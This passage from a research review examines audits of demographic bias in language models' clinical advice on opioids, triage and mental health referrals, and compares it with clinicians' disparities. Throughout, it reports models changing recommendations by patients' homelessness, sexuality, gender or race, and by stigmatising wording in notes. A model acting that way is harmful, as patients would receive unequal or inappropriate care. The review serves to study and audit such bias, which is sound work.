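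Auditors can avoid part of the problem by choosing cases where identity should not matter, as Tonneau and colleagues did with their health questions. Where identity might matter, auditors should decide in advance which differences they would accept. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this. For patients with limited English, they accepted earlier follow-up and more referrals, but not later follow-up or fewer referrals. They accepted no difference in pain relief by insurance. They also made no exemption for age, because doctors can harm older patients both by underestimating how urgent their condition is and by treating them too aggressively near the end of life. The researchers made these judgements themselves, and no clinician approved them.

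An expert's reference answer helps show which group is worse off. If a model recommends the high dose for 30% of White patients and 20% of Black patients, the gap alone does not show which group is getting worse care. If the expert chose the low dose for all of them, the model departs from the expert's advice more often for White patients. Reference answers also help identify a model that gives everyone the same bad treatment, even though its mean paired difference would be zero.

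A single reference answer can be too strict, since competent doctors may disagree. Bellibatlu and colleagues propose a range of acceptable actions for each case, so that auditors can separate a defensible choice from an error. They have not yet completed these ranges. They also warn that counting only the differences within the range would miss the worst outcome, in which a patient's identity leads the model to recommend treatment outside it. The ranges come from the guidelines of the same health system whose disparities prompted the audits, so a model could stay within them and still undertreat everyone.

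### What carries over from research on clinicians

Auditors should hide the purpose of the test, as good vignette studies do. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests they had received earlier and asked what the requests were for. When the same application had appeared under four names, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the applications also differed in quality, the figure fell to 2%. The format of the question also affects the answer. When given a multiple-choice list that included a fairness test, the models picked that option for 74% of the disguised rankings that contained no demographic comparison.

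In this experiment, the models always ranked applications equally when they were identical or differed only in a hobby, so the result doesn't show that a model hides its bias when it recognises a test.

Auditors should also report results separately for each combination of race and sex. Otherwise, a shortfall for one group, like the Black women in Schulman and colleagues' experiment, can look like two separate biases, one by race and one by sex. As with the assumption method, a consistent difference does not show why the identity cue changed the answer.

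Testing one model on 300 cases is like watching one doctor see 300 patients, rather than studying 300 doctors with different habits. Adding cases gives a better picture of that model but shows little about other models, or even about the same model with different settings.

Like doctors' answers to written cases, a model's answer about an invented patient may differ from what happens in practice. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested models on their own, whereas a hospital might add guidelines, automatic safety checks and a clinician who can overrule the advice.

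## Language models' recommendations for pain and opioids

Language models do not consistently reproduce the undertreatment of Black patients' pain. GPT-3 showed a slight bias in that direction in 2021. Audits of later models have mostly found no racial difference in opioid recommendations, and when they did find one, the models usually recommended more opioids for Black patients. Recommendations have varied more with whether the patient was homeless, and far more with which model was used, than with race.

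### A small gap in GPT-3

*Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on cases that a clinician had written so that treatment was the right answer. Each prompt began with three solved examples that didn't state the patient's race or sex. Their answers were "no", a low dose and a high dose. The test case came next and gave the patient's race and sex, with a first name to match. Combining 50 cases with eight pairings of race and sex produced 400 prompts.

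Instead of counting answers, the researchers recorded the probability that GPT-3 would answer "No", leaving the patient without the drug:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 26.6% | 25.4% |
| Hispanic | 26.4% | 25.0% |
| Asian | 26.2% | 25.5% |
| White | 25.3% | 24.8% |

These figures are the probabilities GPT-3 gave to answering "No", not the shares of patients it denied treatment. The highest in any prompt was 36.6%, so "Yes" was almost certainly the more likely answer every time. If GPT-3 had always given its more likely answer, it would have treated everyone. If it had picked answers at random according to these probabilities, it would have refused about 18 more Black women than White men in every 1,000. The gap between Black and White patients in Thompson and colleagues' emergency-department data is 80 in every 1,000.

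The gap between Black women and White men was small but statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The gap between Black and White women was also significant. The 0.6-point gap between Black and White men was not significant after correcting for the 28 possible comparisons. Neither GPT-2 nor GPT-3 had gone through the fine-tuning that later chatbots receive, so these results are fairly direct evidence that a model can learn a slight version of the human disparity from text alone.

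Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, repeated the test on eight later models, including GPT-4, PaLM-2, Llama 2 and three models trained on medical or scientific text. Their overall test showed no significant differences between groups. When they compared groups in pairs, Meditron was less likely to recommend painkillers to Hispanic women for three of the five kinds of pain. But Palmyra-Med was more likely to recommend them to Hispanic women for chronic cancer pain, as was GPT-4 for pain after surgery. Eight groups, five kinds of pain and eight models allow 1,120 such comparisons, so chance could easily produce a few significant differences in opposite directions.

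### False beliefs without a gap in pain ratings

In March 2024, Deb and Rodman gave GPT-4 and Gemini Pro the false-belief test that Hoffman and colleagues had given to medical trainees. For each of the 222 trainees in the original analysis, they created a "twin" by telling the model the trainee's age, sex and year of training. The models then rated the pain of one Black and one White patient, as well as the same statements about biological differences.

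Gemini Pro endorsed 24% of the false statements, compared with 12% for the trainees and 9% for GPT-4. Pain ratings did not differ significantly by race. But when the models and trainees were analyzed together, race and false beliefs interacted significantly. Endorsing more false statements was associated with lower odds of a high pain rating for Black patients relative to White patients (odds ratio 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.64).

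Deb and Rodman report that this interaction did not differ between people and models. But their published table has no term that tests this, and the pooled data include the trainees in whom Hoffman's team had already found the pattern. When Deb and Rodman split each group by its level of false belief, none of the comparisons was significant. The trainees could therefore account for much of the pooled result. A model told to answer for a second-year student may also be predicting what such a student would say, rather than what it would tell a doctor who asked for advice.

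Mitchell (2024) wrote in *All Too Human*, a press release about the study from Rodman's hospital, that both people and models underassessed Black patients' pain "across the board". The study's ratings showed no such gap, and the researchers did not ask the models to choose a treatment.

### Forty hospital cases

Young, Enichen and colleagues (2024), a different team from Young and Matthews, tested treatment recommendations in *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations*. They took 40 real cases of abdominal pain, back pain, headache and muscle or bone pain from a database of hospital notes, and rewrote each case for every combination of six racial categories and two sexes. They then showed the 480 versions to GPT-4 and Gemini. Neither race nor sex had a significant effect on the pain rating, the choice of opioid, its dose or how early in the plan it appeared.

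Gemini had about twice the odds of GPT-4 of recommending a strong opioid (odds ratio 2.05). According to the abstract, Gemini was also more likely to rate pain as severe, but the odds ratio given is 0.57, which means it was less likely to. Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* confirms the odds ratio's direction, reporting that GPT-4's most common rating was "severe" and Gemini's was "moderate". GPT-4 therefore rated pain as more severe but recommended strong opioids less often, so an audit of pain ratings alone could miss unequal prescribing.

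Young and colleagues conclude that models could help doctors treat patients equally, but the null result is too imprecise to support much optimism. As Young and Matthews point out, the analysis did not pair the versions of each case or measure how often answers changed on a rerun. If a third of patients got a strong opioid, an unpaired comparison of 80 Black and 80 White versions would reliably detect only a gap of about 21 percentage points or more, which is over twice the size of the emergency-department gap.

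### Homelessness mattered more than race

*LLM-Guided Pain Management* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger audit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote 1,000 cases of acute pain, half of them in cancer patients, and two physicians checked them. Each case had 34 versions. One used only the word "patient", and the other 33 added a race, an income level, a sexual orientation, a gender identity, homelessness or some combination of these. Ten open and commercial models, named only in the article's supplement, answered ten questions about each version, including one that asked for a treatment on an eight-step scale from no medication to high-dose opioids. The numbers below come from the 2025 version; a journal version followed in 2026.

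The audit's 3.4 million answers concern only 1,000 different patients, so the total makes the evidence seem larger than it is. Each of the 10 models answered 10 questions, once each, about 34 versions of every patient's case.

With no description, the models recommended an opioid in 37.7% of non-cancer cases and 79.5% of cancer cases. The rates were highest for patients described as Black and unhoused, at 41.0% and 84.8%. For non-cancer pain, they were lowest for low-income patients (36.2%) and middle-income patients (35.7%). The table compares some of the groups with the undescribed "patient" in non-cancer cases:

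| Description | Odds ratio for an opioid | Change in risk score | Odds ratio for "stress affects the pain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and unhoused | 1.73 | +1.19 | 8.35 |
| Unhoused | 1.64 | +1.45 | 7.45 |
| White and unhoused | 1.61 | +1.40 | 5.51 |
| Black and gay or lesbian | 1.31 | +0.04 | 2.69 |
| Low income | 0.78 | +0.51 | 2.51 |

An odds ratio of 1.73 can be consistent with a rise from only 37.7% to 41.0%, because the statistical model estimates the effect within each case, and most cases leave little room for one. Suppose a quarter of the cases have a 50% chance of an opioid, and the clinical facts determine the prescription in the rest. Multiplying the odds by 1.73 raises the chance to 63% in that quarter, but raises the overall rate by only about 3 points. For the same reason, a biased doctor changes prescriptions only for borderline patients.

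Race affected the recommendations less than the article's conclusion suggests. Omar and colleagues write that the models consistently recommended significantly more opioids to Black patients, but they report no odds ratio for patients described only as Black. Among homeless patients, the odds were only about 7% higher for Black patients than for White ones (1.73 / 1.61). They also write in the abstract that opioid rates sometimes exceeded 90%, but the highest rate across the ten models together was 85%, so the larger figure may come from individual models. Leyfman, an oncologist, repeats the 90% figure without that context in a summary titled *Socio-Demographic Gaps in Pain Management Guided by Large Language Models*.

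The most discussed finding was an apparent contradiction: the models rated homeless patients as high-risk but still recommended more opioids for them. The risk score is an average of three ratings: addiction risk, drug-seeking risk, and how unlikely the patient is to follow treatment. Nearly two-thirds of the increase for homeless patients came from the third rating. A patient who misses appointments won't necessarily misuse a drug, so the contradiction is weaker than it looks. Race also isn't the main explanation, since White homeless patients had a slightly higher risk score than Black homeless patients.

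Low-income patients received higher risk scores and fewer opioid recommendations, which could reflect suspicion of the poor. But middle-income patients received even fewer opioid recommendations, which is hard to explain that way.

The largest effect was on how often the models judged that psychological stress was affecting a patient's pain, not on their opioid recommendations. For identical symptoms, they made this judgment for 49% of patients with no demographic description, 39% of White patients and 84% of Black homeless patients. Homelessness is stressful, so part of that increase may be reasonable. But a doctor who read this judgment in a summary might look less hard for a physical cause.

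Pain scores, by contrast, were almost identical across groups. This is weak evidence of equal judgement, because every case included the patient's own pain rating. In a pilot by Young and Matthews, models given such ratings mostly copied them.

### Differences between models

Young and Matthews published the newest of these audits in November 2026. In the first of two studies, they tested four small open models on six cases of acute pain. No difference between patients remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with only six cases, the researchers could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations.

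The second, more informative study covered 24 configurations of 17 models, where a configuration is a model with particular settings, such as reasoning on or off. Seventeen of the configurations also answered Q-Pain's 50 cases, three times for each combination of patient identity and cue. The cue was either a statement of the patient's race and sex or a first name, with pronouns indicating sex. Each answer had to include a pain rating, a decision about the opioid, a dose and a one-sentence explanation.

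The researchers made 1,386 comparisons with a White man. Twenty-five had a p value below 0.05, but none remained significant after correction across the whole study. When they corrected only within each configuration and type of outcome, six differences remained significant, all in cases with a stated race and all favouring Black patients. Four were differences of about 0.15 to 0.17 points in the pain rating, too small to matter clinically. The two larger differences came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on, which offered an opioid to White men in 84% of answers and to Black men and Black women about 10 percentage points more often.

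On the Q-Pain cases, the researchers could show that 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were smaller than a quarter of a point, which comes close to proving equality. They could also show that 229 of 238 differences in how often an opioid was offered were below 10 percentage points, but could confirm only 170 as below 5. Many of the cases were too easy to reveal much about differences between patient groups, since nine of the 17 configurations offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time.

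The models differed from one another far more than any of them differed between patients. This table shows some of the results for Q-Pain cases with a stated race:

| Model | White men offered an opioid | White men given the high dose | Largest difference in offers for another group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97% | 26% | −2 points (White women) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 33% | +2 points (White women) |
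| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 50% | +1 point (Black men) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | 84% | 8% | +10 points (Black men) |
| Beam 501B | 92% | 48% | +3 points (Black men) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% | 93% | −1 point (White women) |
| Gemma 3 12B, run locally | 74% | 6% | None |

Recommendations also varied with the models' settings. Gemma 3 recommended the high dose to White men in 6% of answers when a compressed version ran on the researchers' computer, and in 31% when a commercial provider ran the uncompressed version. The two set-ups also used different software and prompt formats, so compression may not be the cause. When set to reason more, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and gpt-oss 120B both rated pain about a third of a point higher but offered opioids 8 to 13 percentage points less often. Higher pain ratings did not go with more opioid prescribing in GPT-4 and Gemini either.

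### Why the audits disagree

The two largest audits disagree less about race than their headline findings suggest. The strongest effects that Omar and colleagues found involve homelessness, which neither Young and Matthews nor Young and colleagues tested. Comparing only the models' treatment of Black and White patients gives a more reassuring result than comparing their treatment of all patients.

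The audits also differed greatly in how small a gap they could detect. Omar and colleagues had 500 cases of each kind and averaged over ten models, so they could detect a gap of 3 points. Young and Matthews analysed each configuration separately, with at most 50 cases. If results vary equally from case to case, ten times as many cases can reveal a gap about a third as large. But when results are averaged over models, one or two unusual models could produce most of the difference.

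Random variation is unlikely to explain the homelessness result, because random changes in the recommendations should largely cancel out over 500 cases and ten models. But Omar and colleagues did not measure how much the recommendations vary when the same case is rerun, so nobody can tell how often a particular patient's recommendation depended on the description.

Young and Matthews consider fine-tuning the simplest explanation for the change since GPT-3, but the method of measurement also changed. Logé and colleagues read GPT-3's probabilities directly, so they could detect a gap of 1.8 points. Young and Matthews had to estimate the probability from three answers per case, and would usually have missed a gap that small. Newer models could therefore still have a small disparity.

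A fixed answer format may also hide bias. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2026) reports on GPT-4o's written answers to leading questions, such as whether to refer patients over 85 with cancer pain to specialists, given that pain is natural in old age. Graders found bias in about a third of the answers. In the published example, GPT-4o strongly recommended the referral but agreed that pain can be a natural part of ageing. A yes-or-no test would have recorded only the recommendation. Because leading questions invite bad answers, the one-third figure does not estimate how often GPT-4o would give biased answers to ordinary questions.

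None of these audits establishes how the strongest current models behave. The commercial models that Young and Matthews tested are smaller, cheaper members of their families, and GPT-4 is several generations old. Roy and colleagues tested the more capable GPT-5.4 on pain cases and found only small differences between groups, but they based their prompts on ten original cases. Stronger models cost more per answer, but a hospital could easily afford to run the same test on them, since Young and Matthews paid about $15 in total for their requests to commercial providers.

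### Comparing models with the human pattern

GPT-3 is the only model in these audits that clearly showed a racial gap in the same direction as emergency-department doctors, and its gap was less than a quarter the size of theirs. The closest recent result is from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which offered an opioid to Black women 6.7 percentage points less often than to White men when first names indicated the patient's race. That difference was not significant after correction, and it did not appear when the prompt stated race directly.

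The models' results for income don't match the human data well either. The models that Omar and colleagues tested recommended fewer opioids for low-income patients, whereas in US primary care, patients on Medicaid were more likely to receive opioids than privately insured patients.

Only some language models match the sex difference found in clinicians' prescribing. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. GPT-3 was also slightly more likely to refuse women pain medication, with an average probability of refusal of 26.1% for women and 25.2% for men. Qwen, one of three Chinese models in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, also suggested that women needed less pain medication. But the newer models in Young and Matthews' audit showed no consistent difference between women and men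 in pain ratings.

A model that recommends more opioids to Black patients has not necessarily corrected the disparity in human prescribing. Omar and colleagues had no reference answers, so they could compare recommendations across groups but could not determine whether those recommendations were appropriate. They suspect overtreatment, partly because the average pain score was only about 6 out of 10. They also compare the 80% opioid rate in cancer cases with research in which 46% to 49% of newly diagnosed cancer patients received an opioid within two years. That comparison overstates the evidence for overtreatment, because the research covers all new cancer patients, while every patient in the audit was in acute pain.

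Their concern about homeless patients is more persuasive. They cite evidence that homelessness is associated with opioid overdose, so an extra prescription without extra follow-up could do harm. They argue that the models failed to recommend that follow-up, but the monitoring score they use is a poor test of this. It averages the number of follow-up visits, the level of monitoring and the number of days of treatment, so a longer prescription counts as closer monitoring.

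According to Q-Pain's reference answers, an opioid was appropriate in all 50 cases, so the DeepSeek model that offered one more often to Black patients was undertreating White men by comparison. The reference dose was always the low one, although the clinician who wrote the cases considered the high dose acceptable too. Llama 3.2 treated every group almost identically but matched the reference answer in only 5% of its responses, because it nearly always chose the high dose.

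## Language models' recommendations for other conditions

Outside pain treatment, auditors have mostly asked models how urgent a case is, which tests it needs, where to treat the patient and whether to assess the patient's mental health. Few have asked which drug to prescribe. A patient's identity usually changes the answers about urgency, tests and place of treatment only slightly, but it can change the answer about mental health in most cases, particularly when the patient is homeless, gay or transgender. Race alone tends to affect the answers less than homelessness, psychiatric history or a sceptical tone in the notes.

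### A thousand emergency cases

Omar and colleagues, who also ran the pain audit that found an effect of homelessness, published the best-known of these studies in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

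The models recommended urgent care, invasive treatment or a mental health assessment more often for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and often suggested only basic tests or none for low- and middle-income patients. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that these differences remained after correction for multiple comparisons.

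An earlier version of the study shows how large the effects were. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, used 500 cases and 23 patient descriptions. For each model, they calculated the average gap between its answers for the described patients and its answers for the same patients with no description:

| Decision | Least affected model | Most affected model |
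|---|---|---|
| Urgent or not | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Tests | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Where to treat the patient | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Mental health assessment | 2.2% | 25.0% |

These averages ignore the direction of each gap, so even an unbiased model would score above zero. If a model changed 10% of its yes-or-no answers whenever someone reran the prompt, it would score about 1.1% over 500 cases by chance alone. The researchers did not rerun their prompts, so noise could account for much of the first row and perhaps of the next two, but not for a score of 25%.

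Across the models combined, patients described as Black, Native American, homeless or transgender were 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more likely to be rated "urgent". This difference is small and favors faster care. A model that had learned from unequal treatment might instead have neglected these patients. The income result looks more like inherited inequality.

The audit provides little evidence about prescribing because its treatment question offered a choice between outpatient care, observation, a hospital ward and intensive care, and named no drugs.

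### Whether the differences were justified

Homeless patients may need mental health assessments more often than other patients do. In the earlier version, two physicians checked for such a need by reviewing cases in which at least five of the nine models had switched to recommending an assessment after the researchers added a description of the patient. They found no clinical reason for an assessment in these cases. One of the patients was a 45-year-old who had hurt their back lifting a heavy box.

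In the published study, researchers compared the models with a baseline set by physicians. The models recommended an assessment for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. That ratio does not isolate the effect of the label, because a model that recommends too many assessments for everyone would also exceed the baseline. Comparing the recommendations with those for the same case without a label is the better test of bias.

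Mentioning sexual orientation at all may cause part of the effect. In four of the five example cases in the earlier version, the label "heterosexual" also led most of the models to recommend an assessment. Doctors seldom record that a patient with back pain is heterosexual, so a model might treat sexuality as relevant to the case when it is mentioned. But this doesn't explain the researchers' finding that LGBTQIA+ patients got more of these recommendations than heterosexual patients did.

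The researchers then challenged GPT-4o about 40 cases in which a description had prompted it to recommend an assessment. They classed the bias as explicit in 30 cases, where the model openly cited the patient's group, and as implicit in the other 10. GPT-4o withdrew 20 of the explicit recommendations and 4 of the implicit ones. Because the label had changed the answer in all 40 cases, the test can't show how often GPT-4o would abandon a sound recommendation under pressure. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases. In the earlier version, that figure applied only to the explicit cases, and the figure for all 40 was 60%.

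### Newer models

Earlier research, such as Omiye and colleagues' 2023 test for race-based medicine, focused on race. Zack and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on writing teaching cases, diagnosing, planning treatment and assessing patients. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports that GPT-4 invented stereotyped patients and recommended advanced imaging less often for underrepresented racial groups.

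Some later tests are more reassuring about race. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* gave nearly all its models perfect scores for neutrality towards demographic groups. But its questions were not designed to provoke bias, and the score penalised biased language instead of comparing treatment across patients. The benchmark also marked down Gemini 2.5 Pro for mentioning a patient's African descent, although this was relevant to the likely kidney disease.

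The effect on mental health assessments has not faded in the same way. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the emergency audit on GPT-5 with 500 cases. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ labels, whereas GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

Access to medical literature doesn't seem to prevent this. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* tested OpenEvidence, a literature-based tool that tens of thousands of US physicians use daily, with the same questions. Its advice on urgency, tests and treatment was consistent across groups, but it recommended mental health screening in 78% to 87% of answers about homeless patients, compared with 9% when the case did not describe the patient. The rate was 22% to 24% for transgender patients and 47% for Black transgender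 women. The test used only 100 cases, but a difference between 9% and around 80% is too large to be noise.

### Dizziness and psychiatric cases

Homelessness had the opposite effect for dizzy patients. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 100 invented emergency cases, both without a sociodemographic description of the patient and with each of 33 descriptions, and repeated every prompt ten times. The models referred homeless patients for mental health care 7.7 percentage points less often than patients with no description. The difference was 9.1 points for Black homeless patients and 12.2 points for Black transgender women. The models recommended brain scans 4 points more often for low-income patients, although such patients had received less testing in the emergency audit.

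These reversals are hard to explain if models simply associate homelessness with mental illness and poverty with cheap care. One untested explanation is that the models already treated anxiety as a possible cause for many of the dizzy patients presented without a description, which would leave room for referrals to fall. In the affected cases, the models must have referred at least 12.2% of those patients, because the rate fell by 12.2 points.

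The differences were largest when the diagnosis was unclear, and clearer clinical information reduced them. That fits the threshold account of how bias affects clinicians.

Psychiatry may be an exception to the mostly reassuring results on race. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) tested four models on ten cases in which the patient's race was absent, implied or stated as African American. The models recommended different treatment for Black patients, according to TechTarget. A clinical neuropsychologist and a social psychologist scored the answers for bias from 0 to 3. Schizophrenia cases showed the most bias, according to *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias*. Ten cases covering five diagnoses are too few to establish how schizophrenia compares with other conditions, and the scores depend on the two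 raters' judgement.

A patient's history can also change how a model interprets psychiatric symptoms. In *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making*, four models rated possible diagnoses for a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). All four rated post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) at about 1 when the case mentioned no trauma and between 5.1 and 6.0 when it included a history of sexual trauma, although they still rated OCD higher. Some increase is reasonable because trauma is relevant to a PTSD diagnosis, whereas a label such as "heterosexual" is not relevant to a case of back pain.

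### Women and men in emergency triage

Hospitals often sort emergency patients by urgency on a five-level scale, a process called triage. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) based 9,368 triage cases on records from a Boston emergency department. For nearly all of them, they made a second version with the patient's gender reversed and a matching first name. GPT-4.1-Nano, the most consistent of five models, gave the two versions different urgency ratings in 9.9% of pairs, while Nemotron-3-Super, the least consistent, did so in 43.8%.

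Those flip rates do not show which sex was disadvantaged. Gemini-3-Flash rated the woman as less urgent in 134 pairs for every 100 in which it rated the man as less urgent. With its flip rate of 11.7%, that is a net gap of about 1.7 percentage points to women's disadvantage. Nemotron changed its answer almost four times as often, but its flips leaned slightly the other way, leaving a net gap of about 1.8 points to men's disadvantage. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the most one-sided, with a ratio of 215 to 100 against women. Even at the lowest flip rate of the five models, that would be a gap of about 3.6 points.

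Noise explains little of Gemini's result, because rerunning identical prompts changed only 0.4% of its answers. Removing the patient's name, age and gender reduced its flip rate to 0.5%. Removing all three also eliminated DeepSeek's tilt against women, but a tilt of 125 to 100 remained when Young and Matthews removed only name and gender. Age is often essential to judging urgency, so hospitals could not safely solve the problem by removing it.

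Asking the models to reason step by step made four of the five flip more often, and all five agreed less with the human triage ratings. Reasoning had reduced bias in the word-association test, so its effect may depend on the task.

Young and Matthews also compared DeepSeek's ratings with later hospital admissions. At the same level of predicted urgency, women and men were admitted at similar rates, with a gap of only 0.013. A model's ratings can therefore look fair when compared with outcomes across groups, even if the model rates the same patient differently when the patient's gender is changed. Admission is also an imperfect standard, because the doctors who decide whom to admit may themselves treat women and men differently.

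The most direct evidence that a model can inherit unequal triage comes from France. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) describes a model that researchers trained to imitate triage decisions in hospital records and then tested on cases with the patient's gender reversed. The model's ratings differed consistently by gender, and the researchers found the same pattern in US records. Young and Matthews report that in related work on more than 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux, identical cases received a lower urgency rating about 2.1% more often when the patient was female. The French researchers caution that their results describe documented decisions, and that drawing conclusions about bedside care would require clinicians to reassess cases without knowing the patient's gender.

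Humans and models show different patterns on race. Young and Matthews cite a matched comparison in which Black patients received lower urgency ratings than White patients and waited longer, whereas the models in the *Nature Medicine* study rated Black patients as slightly more urgent. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examined combinations of race and sex. According to Young and Matthews, it found preferences only in specific clinical contexts.

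### Homelessness, psychiatric history and drug use

The larger effects of social and psychiatric details could reflect prejudice, but these details also carry clinical information. A homeless patient may have nowhere to recover, and a history of drug use can change which diagnoses are likely. Patient outcomes can help distinguish sensible changes in recommendations from harmful ones.

Jarrett and colleagues (2026) used outcomes in this way to study emergency triage. According to the summary in Young and Matthews' pain audit, psychiatric history, frequent visits, homelessness, age and substance use all led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance did not. This is stronger evidence than a flip rate, because a detail's clinical relevance can't justify a change that leaves patients worse off.

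*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* found a similar but weaker ordering. In one set of results, stating a patient's race changed 3.4% to 4.8% of urgency ratings, compared with 6.8% for homelessness or unstable housing, 7.7% for active or past substance use, and 8.2% for a psychiatric diagnosis or hospital stay. But stating that the patient had *no* psychiatric history changed 7.7% of ratings, and stating that they had commercial insurance changed 8.5%. Much of the effect may therefore come from adding any detail on the subject rather than from stigma.

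Here too, the direction of the changes is more informative than their number. In another set of results, stable and unstable housing each changed about 18% of urgency ratings, but stable housing almost always lowered them, while unstable housing mostly raised them. A history of leaving hospital against medical advice changed 33% of ratings, again mostly upwards. Active or past substance use changed 26%, but about three-quarters of those changes lowered the urgency. These models would therefore have moved some stigmatised patients up the queue, which can delay care for others, and made many patients with a history of substance use wait longer.

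### How the notes and messages are worded

Sceptical notes led models to recommend less care, which is the effect people usually fear from bias. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Clinical experts wrote one neutral case each for sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. The researchers then replaced up to 21 phrases with wording that expressed doubt, blame or contempt. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who "is insisting" on it. They also varied the patient's demographic details in 128 combinations.

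All nine models tended to choose less intensive care after reading the stigmatising notes. A single stigmatising sentence significantly changed their decisions, and more sentences had a larger effect. Sentences expressing doubt about the patient's symptoms reduced treatment the most. The wording affected decisions far more than the patient's name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation.

The sickle cell case is particularly relevant to prescribing because the models had to choose between a non-opioid painkiller and three opioid doses. Treatment changed less in this case than in the other three, perhaps because sickle cell pain has standard protocols. Treatment changed most for fibromyalgia, which has no objective test.

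The pattern resembles human behaviour more closely than the results on race do. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which physicians also treated patients less aggressively after reading stigmatising notes. But the study used demographic variations of only four cases. Some replacements also changed the apparent facts. Calling a patient "narcotic dependent" is a different clinical claim from saying that the patient usually needs opioids during pain crises, and a careful doctor might respond to it differently. The scoring gave the most points to the most extensive treatment, which is not always the best.

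Having the models reason longer reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Asking a model to first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well, which suggests that models are poor at finding the wording that influences them.

The way patients write can also affect models' recommendations. Gourabathina and colleagues (2025), at MIT, altered messages from patients without changing the medical content. Typos, extra white space and colourful language made the models' treatment recommendations less accurate. The models were also consistently less accurate for women, even after the researchers had removed every explicit sign of gender. An audit that changes only the stated race or sex in a cleanly written case would miss both problems. The errors linked to writing style could most affect patients who write in a second language or have little schooling.

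### What the reviews count

The systematic review that describes Zack's findings covered 24 studies published up to July 2024, and 22 of them found bias. Gender bias appeared in 15 of the 16 studies that examined it, and racial or ethnic bias in 10 of 11.

The figure for race is hard to reconcile with the rest of the review, which describes three studies that found no significant racial difference, one in the tone of generated medical text and two in GPT-4's diagnoses. The reviewers may have counted a study as positive if any of its measures differed. Many of the 24 studies examined recommendation letters, advice to students or the adjectives that Spanish-language models use for women, rather than treatment.

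Selective publication could considerably inflate the share of studies that find bias. In the review, 22 of 24 studies (92%) found it. If journals published every study that found bias but only one in five that did not, the 2 null results would represent 10, and the true share would be 22 of 32, or 69%. The reviewers acknowledge this problem, though nobody knows how large it is. They also judged that seven of the studies handled other possible explanations poorly or unclearly.

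Two newer reviews, of 38 and 92 studies, also describe bias as pervasive, according to Young and Matthews' pain audit. Reviewing more studies doesn't help much if they share the same weaknesses. For example, few audits measure a noise floor. This seriously weakens reports of small differences in triage and testing, and any claim based only on a flip rate. It weakens the finding on mental health assessments much less, because the gaps there are large and several audits of emergency cases agree on their direction.

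## From a model's recommendation to a patient's prescription

An AI tool's recommendation can widen or narrow a disparity in prescribing only if it changes what doctors prescribe. In experiments, clinicians often follow AI advice even when it is wrong. Whether following it makes prescribing more or less equal depends on the model's bias, the doctor's bias, and whether doctors follow the advice equally often for every group of patients.

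### Biased advice as an instruction or a warning

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested whether a biased model could make clinicians treat people unequally. They recruited 438 clinicians from the United States and Canada and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether he was Black or White and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

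One group of participants had no AI advice. The others saw suggestions from either an unbiased model or one that recommended the police much more often for Black and Muslim men. The advice took the form of an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The table gives odds ratios for the clinicians' decisions to call the police:

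| Advice | Black men, compared with White men | Muslim men, compared with men of unstated religion | When the AI suggested police or raised a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Unbiased, instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Biased, instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Unbiased, flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Biased, flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

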